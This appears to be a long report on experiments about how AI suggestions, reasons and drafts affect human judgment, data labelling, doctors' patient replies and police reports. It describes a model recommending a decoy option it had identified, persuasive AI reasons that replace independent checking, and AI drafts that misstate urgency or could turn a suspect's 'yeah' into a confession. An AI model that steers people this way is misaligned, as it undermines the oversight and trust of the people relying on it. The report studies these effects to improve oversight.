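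The two analyses rank the four groups in exactly opposite orders. They also differ on whether people were more accurate on tasks with or without errors. This reversal could mean that one analysis mistakenly counted accurate answers as inaccurate. If the mistake is in the second analysis, the assumptions exercise worked quite well, but if the second analysis is right, the exercise did harm. Until someone settles this, the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

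These exercises withheld nothing, because participants did them after reading the plan and the draft and rating how ready they were. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried several versions, and only one preferred no exercise. People may be more willing to accept a question about an answer they can see than a delay before they can see it.

### Moving the summary

A website can also leave the AI's answer visible but put it somewhere less prominent. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 people and four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. For half of them, the reviews came before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative, so a summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

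Summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when shown before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when shown after. Negative summaries had the larger effect. The reviews had about as much influence whether people read them first or second, and people tended to side with the reviews when they conflicted with the summaries.

The late summary may have had a smaller effect for reasons other than anchoring. Someone who has just read the reviews should learn little from a summary of them, and has good reason to ignore one that contradicts them. Either way, the result supports showing the source material first when people will read both. The experiment ensured that participants did, but a shopper on a real website can read a summary at the top of the page and leave, or may give up before reaching one at the bottom.

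About 28% of the time, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their ratings more. The reverse happened only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That may be part of the explanation, but a source can also help by confirming an earlier impression, which wouldn't change anyone's rating.

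Placement made less difference in search results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle, or not at all. Reading a summary moved people's attitudes towards the view in the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top, but placement did not significantly affect people's intentions or their support for policies.

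Judging by the reported averages, moving a summary to the middle of the page seems to have removed between a third and a half of its effect on attitudes. Moving the summary down is therefore not enough to avoid influencing users, but removing it would also take away any useful information it contained.

### A model that only asks questions

A designer can also tell a language model not to give an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making* (2025), participants faced several scenarios that tend to bring out biases. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a version of Google's Gemini, and a third had to send the model at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to consult the model, but their version had instructions to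 ask questions and not to give answers.

In one scenario, participants have booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offers a better room for free. Choosing the library makes sense whether they have paid the hotel £300 or £30, but people are more likely to stay with the hotel if they have paid more. In a second scenario, a taxi driver has taken the route with the lower risk of delay, and the passenger has either caught or missed a flight. People tend to abandon that route after one missed flight. In a third, participants judged whether it is acceptable to save five people from a runaway train by diverting it towards one person, or by pushing a man in front of it.

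| | No AI | AI on request | Had to consult AI | Had to consult AI that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the experiment | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time (minutes:seconds) | 5:59 | 7:20 | 9:49 | 9:48 |
| Effect of money already spent (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Effect of one bad outcome (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Gap between diverting the train and pushing the man (points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56 |

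When a question had a better answer, the ordinary model, which gave answers, helped the most. It also nearly eliminated an anchoring effect. BIT asked how many babies are born in the US each day, after mentioning a random number, either 100 or 50,000. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without AI, but only about 2,000 among people who had to consult the ordinary model. The questioning model did not significantly reduce any of these three biases. That isn't surprising for the births question, since people can't work out the answer by reflection.

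The ordinary model also gave some poor advice. People who had to consult it when choosing between magazine subscriptions were more easily swayed by a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better. In BIT's own tests, the model could identify the decoy and then recommend the option it was meant to promote.

On the moral question, only the questioning model made a significant difference. People who used it gave more similar answers about diverting the train and pushing the man. BIT suggests that the questions led them to notice what the two cases have in common. This is the most encouraging result for using AI to help people make value judgments without making the judgments for them. But more consistent answers are not necessarily better, because a person can have a principled reason to treat the cases differently, such as that pushing the man uses him as a means. The result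 also comes from a single scenario in an experiment that made many comparisons.

Dropout makes all these results less certain. More than a third of the people assigned to the questioning model quit, compared with 6% of those without AI, and those who quit differed from those who stayed. If the people who stayed were those who most enjoy reflecting, the questioning model would look more effective than it is. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink considerably or reverse.

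People also did not seem to learn anything lasting from consulting either model. When BIT took the AI away and gave everyone new questions on the decoy effect and sunk costs, it found no significant differences between the groups.

### Reasons as an alternative to withholding

An AI could explain its suggestions and leave people to judge them, which would avoid the delay and the dropout. This might help if people follow bad advice because they can't see what it rests on. In the carbohydrate experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, and participants using the ordinary designs still followed 64% of the AI's mistakes. That experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because no group saw suggestions without them.

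In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 proposals. The proposals had been submitted to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Screeners decided whether each proposal should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or with the same recommendation and written reasons for it.

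With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Giving reasons made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to agree when the AI rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, but made no significant difference when the criterion was objective, meaning that it depended on measurable facts. The AI affected experts about as much as volunteers.

This result is a concern for judgments reserved for people, because the AI's prose had the most influence on the subjective questions. Organizations ask people to screen proposals largely to answer those questions, since software can check whether an application meets the formal requirements.

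The later conference version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but the group that saw the AI's reasons did no better than the group that saw only its recommendations. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the researchers find in a newer version that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who saw reasons were more likely to reject proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced.

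The panel's view is a reasonable standard but an imperfect one, since a proposal it liked might still fail. Wrong rejections are still the more worrying mistake at this stage, because nobody looks again at a strong proposal that the screener has rejected, while a weak one that passes can be rejected in the next round.

### How good reasons support bad advice

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong recommendation about as easily as for a right one. If it wrongly rates a proposal as unoriginal, it will also produce a sensible paragraph explaining why. The screener checks whether the paragraph makes sense and sees that it does. To find the mistake, they would have to go back to the proposal and compare it with others, and a good paragraph makes that seem unnecessary. Wright quotes the researchers as saying that reasons work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

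An example with invented figures shows how this can raise agreement without improving decisions. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 proposals.

| Invented figures, 100 proposals | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that screeners follow (of 80) | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations that screeners follow (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Total followed | 70 | 79 |
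| Correct decisions | 70 | 69 |

Screeners with bare recommendations make 60 correct decisions by following the AI and 10 by overruling it. Adding reasons persuades them to follow the AI in four more cases where it is right and five more where it is wrong, so agreement rises by nine and correct decisions fall by one. Reasons improve decisions only if they persuade people more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. That is more likely when people can easily check the reasons, which may be why the screeners' response to reasons depended on the type of criterion. A screener can look up whether a proposal includes a budget, but not whether it is exciting.

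Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for rejecting a proposal were more likely to overrule it, especially when they could read an explanation. So reasons may help people who treat them as claims to check. But some of those screeners may have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for support for their own view.

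The problem may extend to medicine. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by DHInsights (2026), primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did gain from an AI that gave its reasons, but agreeing with it uncritically would also have raised their scores.

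### When holding back is worth the cost

For questions with a right answer, the evidence supports holding back the AI's answer mainly when the AI is often wrong and the person could do better alone. In the experiment where members of the public chose ingredients, both conditions held on the questions that the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. By the rough calculation above, those would be cases where the AI has more than about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Picking out those cases, like dividing cases between radiologists and an AI, works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which a company could check against past decisions.

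Letting people consult the AI on request is the easiest of these designs to try. In the BIT trial, it added about a minute and a half to a six-minute task, and fewer people quit than when they had to consult the AI. It also significantly reduced the anchoring effect in the births question, but did not significantly reduce the other biases. A 30-second wait per decision adds 90 seconds a day for a manager who makes three important decisions, and an hour and 40 minutes for a clerk who makes 200 small ones.

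Dropout rates from online experiments don't apply directly to a workplace, where people can't close the browser and leave. They are more likely to enter an arbitrary first answer or look at their phones during the wait. The carbohydrate experiment took 15 minutes and the longest sessions in the other forcing experiments took about an hour, so we don't know whether any of these designs would still make people think after six months of use.

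For value judgments, the case for withholding the AI's answer depends less on accuracy, and the experiments offer less guidance. The questioning model is promising, but the evidence for it comes from one moral dilemma. The screening experiment suggests a simpler approach, in which the AI would report on the objective criteria and give no opinion on the subjective ones. Screeners would still save time on the checks that software does well. None of the three groups in that experiment worked this way, so we don't yet know whether the AI's report on the facts would still influence screeners' opinions.

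## Human raters who see the AI's label first

A screener who follows a bad recommendation misjudges one proposal, but a bad label can do more damage because AI developers use people's labels to both train and test models. Raters, also called annotators, might mark whether a comment is abusive or whether a sentence is accurate. Developers treat these labels as "ground truth", meaning the correct answers, and measure a model's accuracy as the share of items on which it matches the raters.

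Labelling is slow, so many projects have a model propose a label for each item and pay people to check the labels. Researchers call this pre-annotation. If the raters adopt the model's labels without judging them independently, developers who test the model against the raters' labels are comparing it with itself.

### How a model's label comes back as a human one

A small example with invented figures shows how this happens.

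1. A model labels 100 online comments as abusive or acceptable. Raters working alone would agree with 70 of these labels.
2. The raters see the model's label already filled in. They keep the 70 they agree with, and also accept 20 of the 30 that they would have labelled differently.
3. The developers compare the model's labels with the raters' and report an accuracy of 90%. The model is no better than before.
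4. The developers train the next model on the same 100 labels, including the 20 that raters would not have chosen themselves. That model then fills in the labels for the next batch.

If the model agrees with independent raters on a share *a* of items, and raters who see its labels first accept a share *s* of the labels they would otherwise have changed, the model's measured accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*. Here *a* is 0.7 and *s* is 2/3, so measured accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

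The labels also distort comparisons with other models. Suppose another model agrees with independent raters on 75 comments, including 12 of the 20 whose labels changed when raters saw the AI's label first. Scored against the changed labels, it loses those 12 matches and gains the other eight, so its total falls to 71.

| Invented figures, 100 comments | Raters worked alone | Raters saw the first model's labels |
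|---|---|---|
| First model's measured accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Rival model's measured accuracy | 75% | 71% |

The better model now looks much worse. But the raters may have been wrong about some of the 20 comments, in which case the first model's labels improved the data. Developers can check this when the question has a right answer that someone can look up, but they have only the raters to ask when the question is what people find abusive.

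### Labels with no single right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had drawn up 20 themes for these conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines and not wanting to catch the virus. Five people read each quote and marked the themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three people marked it. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as text below the quote, as text with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

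Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed for a quote. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. This implies that majorities accepted roughly 70 to 80% of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected. The note about AI made little difference. Highlighting increased unanimity the most. The five people unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, and 38% when the form had already highlighted them.

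Like teams that use the same AI agent, raters who see the same suggestion are not independent, and a majority vote can amplify the suggestion's influence. If each rater working alone has a 30% chance of marking a certain theme, the chance that at least three of five mark it is about 16%. If a suggestion doubles each rater's chance to 60%, the chance of a majority roughly quadruples, to about 68%.

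People took longer with the suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted answers and 78 seconds with text. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns, but they did no better on two simple test questions that the researchers had mixed into the task.

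Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels the raters did not give or misses labels they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 0.44 and 0.79 on the same test. On one theme, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

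The suggestions would also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the least common personal motivation. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, making it tied for second most common.

The second set of labels may have been better. The task was hard, agreement among unaided raters was low to medium, and the suggestions may have taught people how to apply 20 unfamiliar themes. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided raters. Both models may have applied the themes more accurately than the raters did, or they may have shared a different interpretation of them. Labels from the community workers who wrote the themes could help settle this. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, a score of 0.79 partly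 measures how persuasive GPT-4's suggestions were, and a developer with only the assisted labels could not tell how much.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A person who rejects a prefilled label may then have to find the right one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work discourages people from reporting errors. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

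The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to enter a correction were more reluctant to mark figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found no significant change. When a developer is testing a model, both effects inflate the model's score, because every figure that a rater leaves alone counts as a success. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones that the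 first group rejects.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a clear difference. People who had just seen three errors in a row were no better at finding the next one.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, some participants had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. The test also favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may overlook errors when they check their own systems.

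Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what should count as a company's emissions. If this is typical, human review will remove most typing errors from a dataset but leave many errors of meaning for the next model to learn. The experiment had no group without suggestions, though, so we can't tell how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

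### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can help raters without suggesting a label. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), as part of their work on "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. They asked online workers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Skilled raters had already labelled the sentences, so the researchers could compare the workers' answers with those labels.

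The researchers also built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for majorities of workers.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, majorities of workers were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Giving people only these sentences and using the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

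They then tested nine kinds of help, each with a different group of about 70 people, and a tenth group worked without help. The figures below are for the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without AI |

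The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw them had less searching to do but still had to reach a verdict. A quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

In another version, raters saw two complete arguments from the AI, one for each verdict. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than raters working alone. Jain and colleagues note that the AI was not trained to argue both sides, and that many raters may have ignored the arguments because there was twice as much to read as in the next longest version. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the farming cooperative researchers' suggestion that two-sided arguments could fix one-sided advice.

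The AI still has some influence if it chooses the evidence, as with the pathology tool that selects parts of an image. For a subjective label, it's also less clear what would count as evidence without a verdict. An AI could show someone rating comments for abuse the rest of the conversation, but highlighting the rudest phrase would already be a suggestion.

The benefit may not last, either. When the researchers repeated the test with more practised raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters significantly less accurate. Practice also makes the paper's best result harder to interpret. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the hard sentences were decided by majority vote among raters who saw quotations. The researchers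 compared this with 89.3% from the first round, but many of the raters had gained experience in between, and practised raters without help later reached 90.3%.

### Which statements to leave to people

The results of a larger fact-checking experiment are less favourable to withholding. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the most accurate way to divide work between people and an AI. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the radiology study that favoured giving most cases to either the AI or a doctor.

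Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after judging each statement. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, gave no reasons, only a probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

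In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability *x* and compared this with an AI that picks the likelier answer, which is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At a probability of 50%, the AI can only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see its assessment. The most accurate policy is therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the ones in between to people. With GPT-4o, people would decide about 45% of the statements.

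*V* was convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl, so showing people the precise probability was always at least as good as showing them a blurred average. For example, people were right about 73% of the time when the probability was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%. If half of the statements had each probability, people who saw the exact probabilities would be right about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 63% if they saw only the average, about 52%. A vaguer message could work better in other settings, such as one where people stopped making an effort whenever the AI seemed sure.

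The second stage tested five policies. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, for a total of 80,000 judgments.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements among those left to people | 74.7% |
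| The AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI was right 73.3% of the time when it made every decision. Answering "true" every time would have been right about 65% of the time, only a few points less than people working without the AI.

### Where this conflicts with the case for withholding

With people deciding every statement, hiding the AI's assessment lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. People who saw the assessment made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the assessment was certain than when it was undecided. But this did little harm to their own judgment. The larger problem was that they followed the AI too little, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mostly to overconfidence. When people said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

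This is almost the reverse of the carbohydrate experiment, in which people followed most of the AI's bad suggestions. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A bare probability is less persuasive than a recommendation with reasons, and it shows people when the AI's confidence is low. The fact-checkers also learned after every answer whether they or the AI had been right.

Once the AI decides the statements it is confident about, showing people its assessment of the others hardly affects accuracy. The difference was 0.2 points and could easily be due to chance. People can do little with a probability near 50%. This fits Google DeepMind's results, where the useful help on hard sentences was a quotation rather than a verdict. A company that wants independent human judgment on the uncertain cases can therefore hide the AI's assessment with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as it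 lets the AI decide the rest.

Better models further reduce the share of decisions best left to people. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would leave 13.9% of them to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided all of them while seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

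### Labels for training and labels for testing

The fact-checking experiment could measure accuracy because annotators had checked the statements against Wikipedia before GPT-4o existed. A developer who used the most accurate policy to create a new test would have no such independent labels. GPT-4o would label more than half of the items and then score 100% on them when tested. The policy makes sense for producing training data on questions with right answers, but not for evaluating the model.

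Preferences are a harder case because, as Jain and colleagues point out, people are by definition the more accurate judges of what people prefer. A model may predict those preferences well, but developers can only check this with people who have not seen the prediction.

Independent human labels also have faults. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and for 12 of them the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of a strong model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. Developers therefore need someone to examine the disagreements, ideally without knowing which label came from the model. That person should also check some items on which the model and the raters agree. Otherwise the review can only raise the model's score, because nobody will find the items both got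 wrong.

Developers can get a fair test by having people label a random sample of items without suggestions, while keeping prefilled labels for the rest. If a model agrees with independent raters about 70% of the time, a sample of 400 items would measure that rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. Unaided raters in the New York study took 54 seconds per quote. At that speed, having five raters label each item in the sample would take about 30 hours of work in total.

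## Drafts that professionals sign

A doctor or police officer who starts from an AI draft gets a whole document, whereas a rater who checks a model's label accepts or rejects one answer. The draft may contain answers to a dozen questions that nobody has listed, such as what happened and how serious it is. Hospitals and police departments rely on the professional, who can change every word before signing, to catch the model's mistakes.

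### How a draft reaches a doctor's inbox

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a website or app linked to their medical records. The number of patient messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Clinicians can spend 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, more than a third of it outside working hours, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*.

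Epic, which makes a widely used medical records system, has built language models into its inbox to help clinicians answer patients' messages. When a message arrives, the software sends it to a model, usually with information from the patient's record, and shows the clinician a draft reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes how clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York could click "Start with Draft", begin from scratch or use their usual reply window. The patient receives nothing until the clinician sends a reply.

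Suppose a patient writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. Her doctor has to decide whether she might have a blood clot and needs to be seen today, then explain the decision kindly and clearly. Hospitals mostly want AI to help with the explanation, but any reply it drafts will also contain a medical judgment about the possible clot.

### Faulty drafts that doctors sent

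In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in drafts. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

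In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five flagged the diabetic emergency. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

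If at least 65% of the doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent that draft unedited, then at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to check whether its doctors read the drafts would have counted those doctors as careful.

No group in the experiment answered the same messages without drafts, so some of these doctors might have overlooked the child's symptoms anyway. They also knew that no patient would receive their replies. Still, few hospitals would accept a safeguard that fails two times out of three, even if some of those failures would have happened without the AI.

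### Replies that came to resemble the draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' replies with and without a draft. In 2023, six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

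The medical content of the replies also changed, which matters more than the extra length. Chen and colleagues sorted the content of each reply into ten categories. The edited replies differed clearly from those doctors had written alone, but not detectably from the drafts. The drafts contained more education and advice on self-care than the doctors' own replies, and less often included instructions to come in or a description of what the doctor would do next.

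The doctors judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 7.1% of their 156 assessments, and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got wrong or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The doctors also thought the draft made them more efficient in 77% of assessments.

Drafts made the doctors more consistent with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues see both a possible improvement in consistency and a sign that doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Consistency helps if the shared advice is good. But a kappa of 0.10 means that the doctors barely agreed when they worked alone, so we can't assume that any one doctor's unaided reply was correct and that the draft made it worse.

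The study was small and used a model now several generations old. Newer models probably judge urgency better, which would make the drafts safer but wouldn't show whether the doctor still forms an opinion.

### What drafts save

In live use, clinicians ignore most drafts. Across more than 55,000 messages at NYU, clinicians who were shown a draft started with it 19.4% of the time. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch.

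Reading a draft takes time even if the clinician then rejects it. TechTarget quotes the NYU researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. With the rounded figures, drafts save an average of 0.194 × 24, or about 4.7 seconds, per message. The other 80.6% of drafts go unused, so clinicians lose time overall if they spend more than 4.7 / 0.806, or about 6 seconds, on each of those. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages and assumes that clinicians don't use drafts mainly for the easy messages.

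A much larger study at Columbia University's medical centre covered 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians from 2023 to 2025. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced drafts, but was 29.5% shorter when a clinician used one. Both can be true if clinicians use drafts for simple messages they would have answered quickly anyway, while unused drafts slow down the other replies. The hospital did not assign the tool at random, so unrelated changes after its introduction may also have affected turnaround time.

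The share of replies sent after hours did not fall significantly. Among clinicians who used drafts, that share was 3.67 percentage points lower for daytime questions about test results but 4.52 points higher for messages that arrived outside working hours. Yesil suggests that having a draft makes it easier to answer from home. Patients may like this, but it is a surprising result because hospitals bought the tool partly to reduce burnout.

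Drafts can also make work feel easier without making it faster. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review, describes a five-week pilot in which clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies. They reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, but spent as much time reading and writing as before. In a longer pilot, drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per reply and clinicians only three, perhaps because support staff answer more of the routine questions that need no medical judgment.

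Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes a study that separated scheduling questions from medical ones. Doctors spent the most time per message on edits to clinical interpretations, but edits about scheduling were so common that they took the most time in total. A hospital could save time by giving the model access to the appointment calendar, since checking whether an appointment is available doesn't need to be reserved for a person.

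### Police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon, drafts police reports. A police report records what an officer saw and did, and prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers may rely on it months later. Draft One uses the audio from the officer's body camera but not the video. It transcribes the audio and uses a language model to turn the dialogue into a narrative in the officer's voice.

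The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and that it matches their recollection, and puts the text into the report. The draft contains bracketed blanks for the officer to deal with. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* gives an example about a driver stopped for speeding near a school. The draft has a blank marked "INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation" after a sentence about the verbal warning. Other blanks are for any checks on the driver's licence and for whatever happened after the camera stopped.

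These blanks keep the model's input out of chosen parts of the draft, while the model writes the rest. The licence blank is for a fact the microphone may not have picked up. The blank about the warning is closer to a reserved judgment, because only the officer knows why they let the driver off. If the model supplied a plausible reason, such as the driver's politeness, the officer could easily accept it and later repeat it in court.

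But the model also places the blanks. It leaves one where it detects a gap, which doesn't help with misinterpretations it fails to detect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that they are listening. A model could write this up as agreement, or even a confession, without leaving a blank, because nothing seems to be missing.

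Silent events are also easy to leave out of a draft based on audio. If a driver kept one hand inside his jacket throughout the stop, the audio would not show it. A general blank for "additional actions" might prompt the officer to add this, but only if the officer remembers the hand and realizes that it belongs there.

### Do the blanks make officers read?

Axon also presents the blanks as a check that officers proofread the drafts. It states on its website that officers must fill them in before they can copy or submit the text, but EFF found that officers could also quickly delete them, which takes less thought. EFF also reports that a bug, which Axon disclosed to the police department in Frederick, Colorado, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts on at least three occasions.

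Even when a blank works as intended, it proves only that the officer read the words around it. An officer can type "none" into a box about licence checks without looking at the previous paragraph. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) doubts that officers will always review drafts carefully enough to catch invented details and transcription errors.

In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, Axon describes an optional setting that police departments can turn on to put obvious errors into the draft, which the officer has to remove before submitting it. This checks attention more directly than a blank does, because an officer can't find the error without reading at least some of the text. But an officer who spots an obvious error, such as a spaceship in a traffic report, may still miss a subtler one, such as a "yeah" that the draft has turned into a confession. In the experiment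 with companies' emissions figures, people caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that broke the reporting rules.

Neither Axon's descriptions nor EFF's investigation reports what share of real errors officers catch with these settings on or off. Axon could measure this fairly easily by planting realistic mistakes in training exercises and randomly assigning officers to drafts with blanks, obvious errors, both or neither.

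Axon told Police Magazine that the process for using Draft One "shouldn't be too easy to breeze through" and needed enough "friction points" for officers to take each step seriously. By default, officers also couldn't use the tool for felonies or incidents with arrests, but departments could change this. Fortune (2024) reported that Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it on any kind of case.

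### The missing first draft

EFF objected mainly that nobody could find out afterwards what the AI had written. Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version, and the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. If a report described a "threatening gesture", a defence lawyer could not tell whether the officer remembered the gesture or the model had inferred it from the audio.

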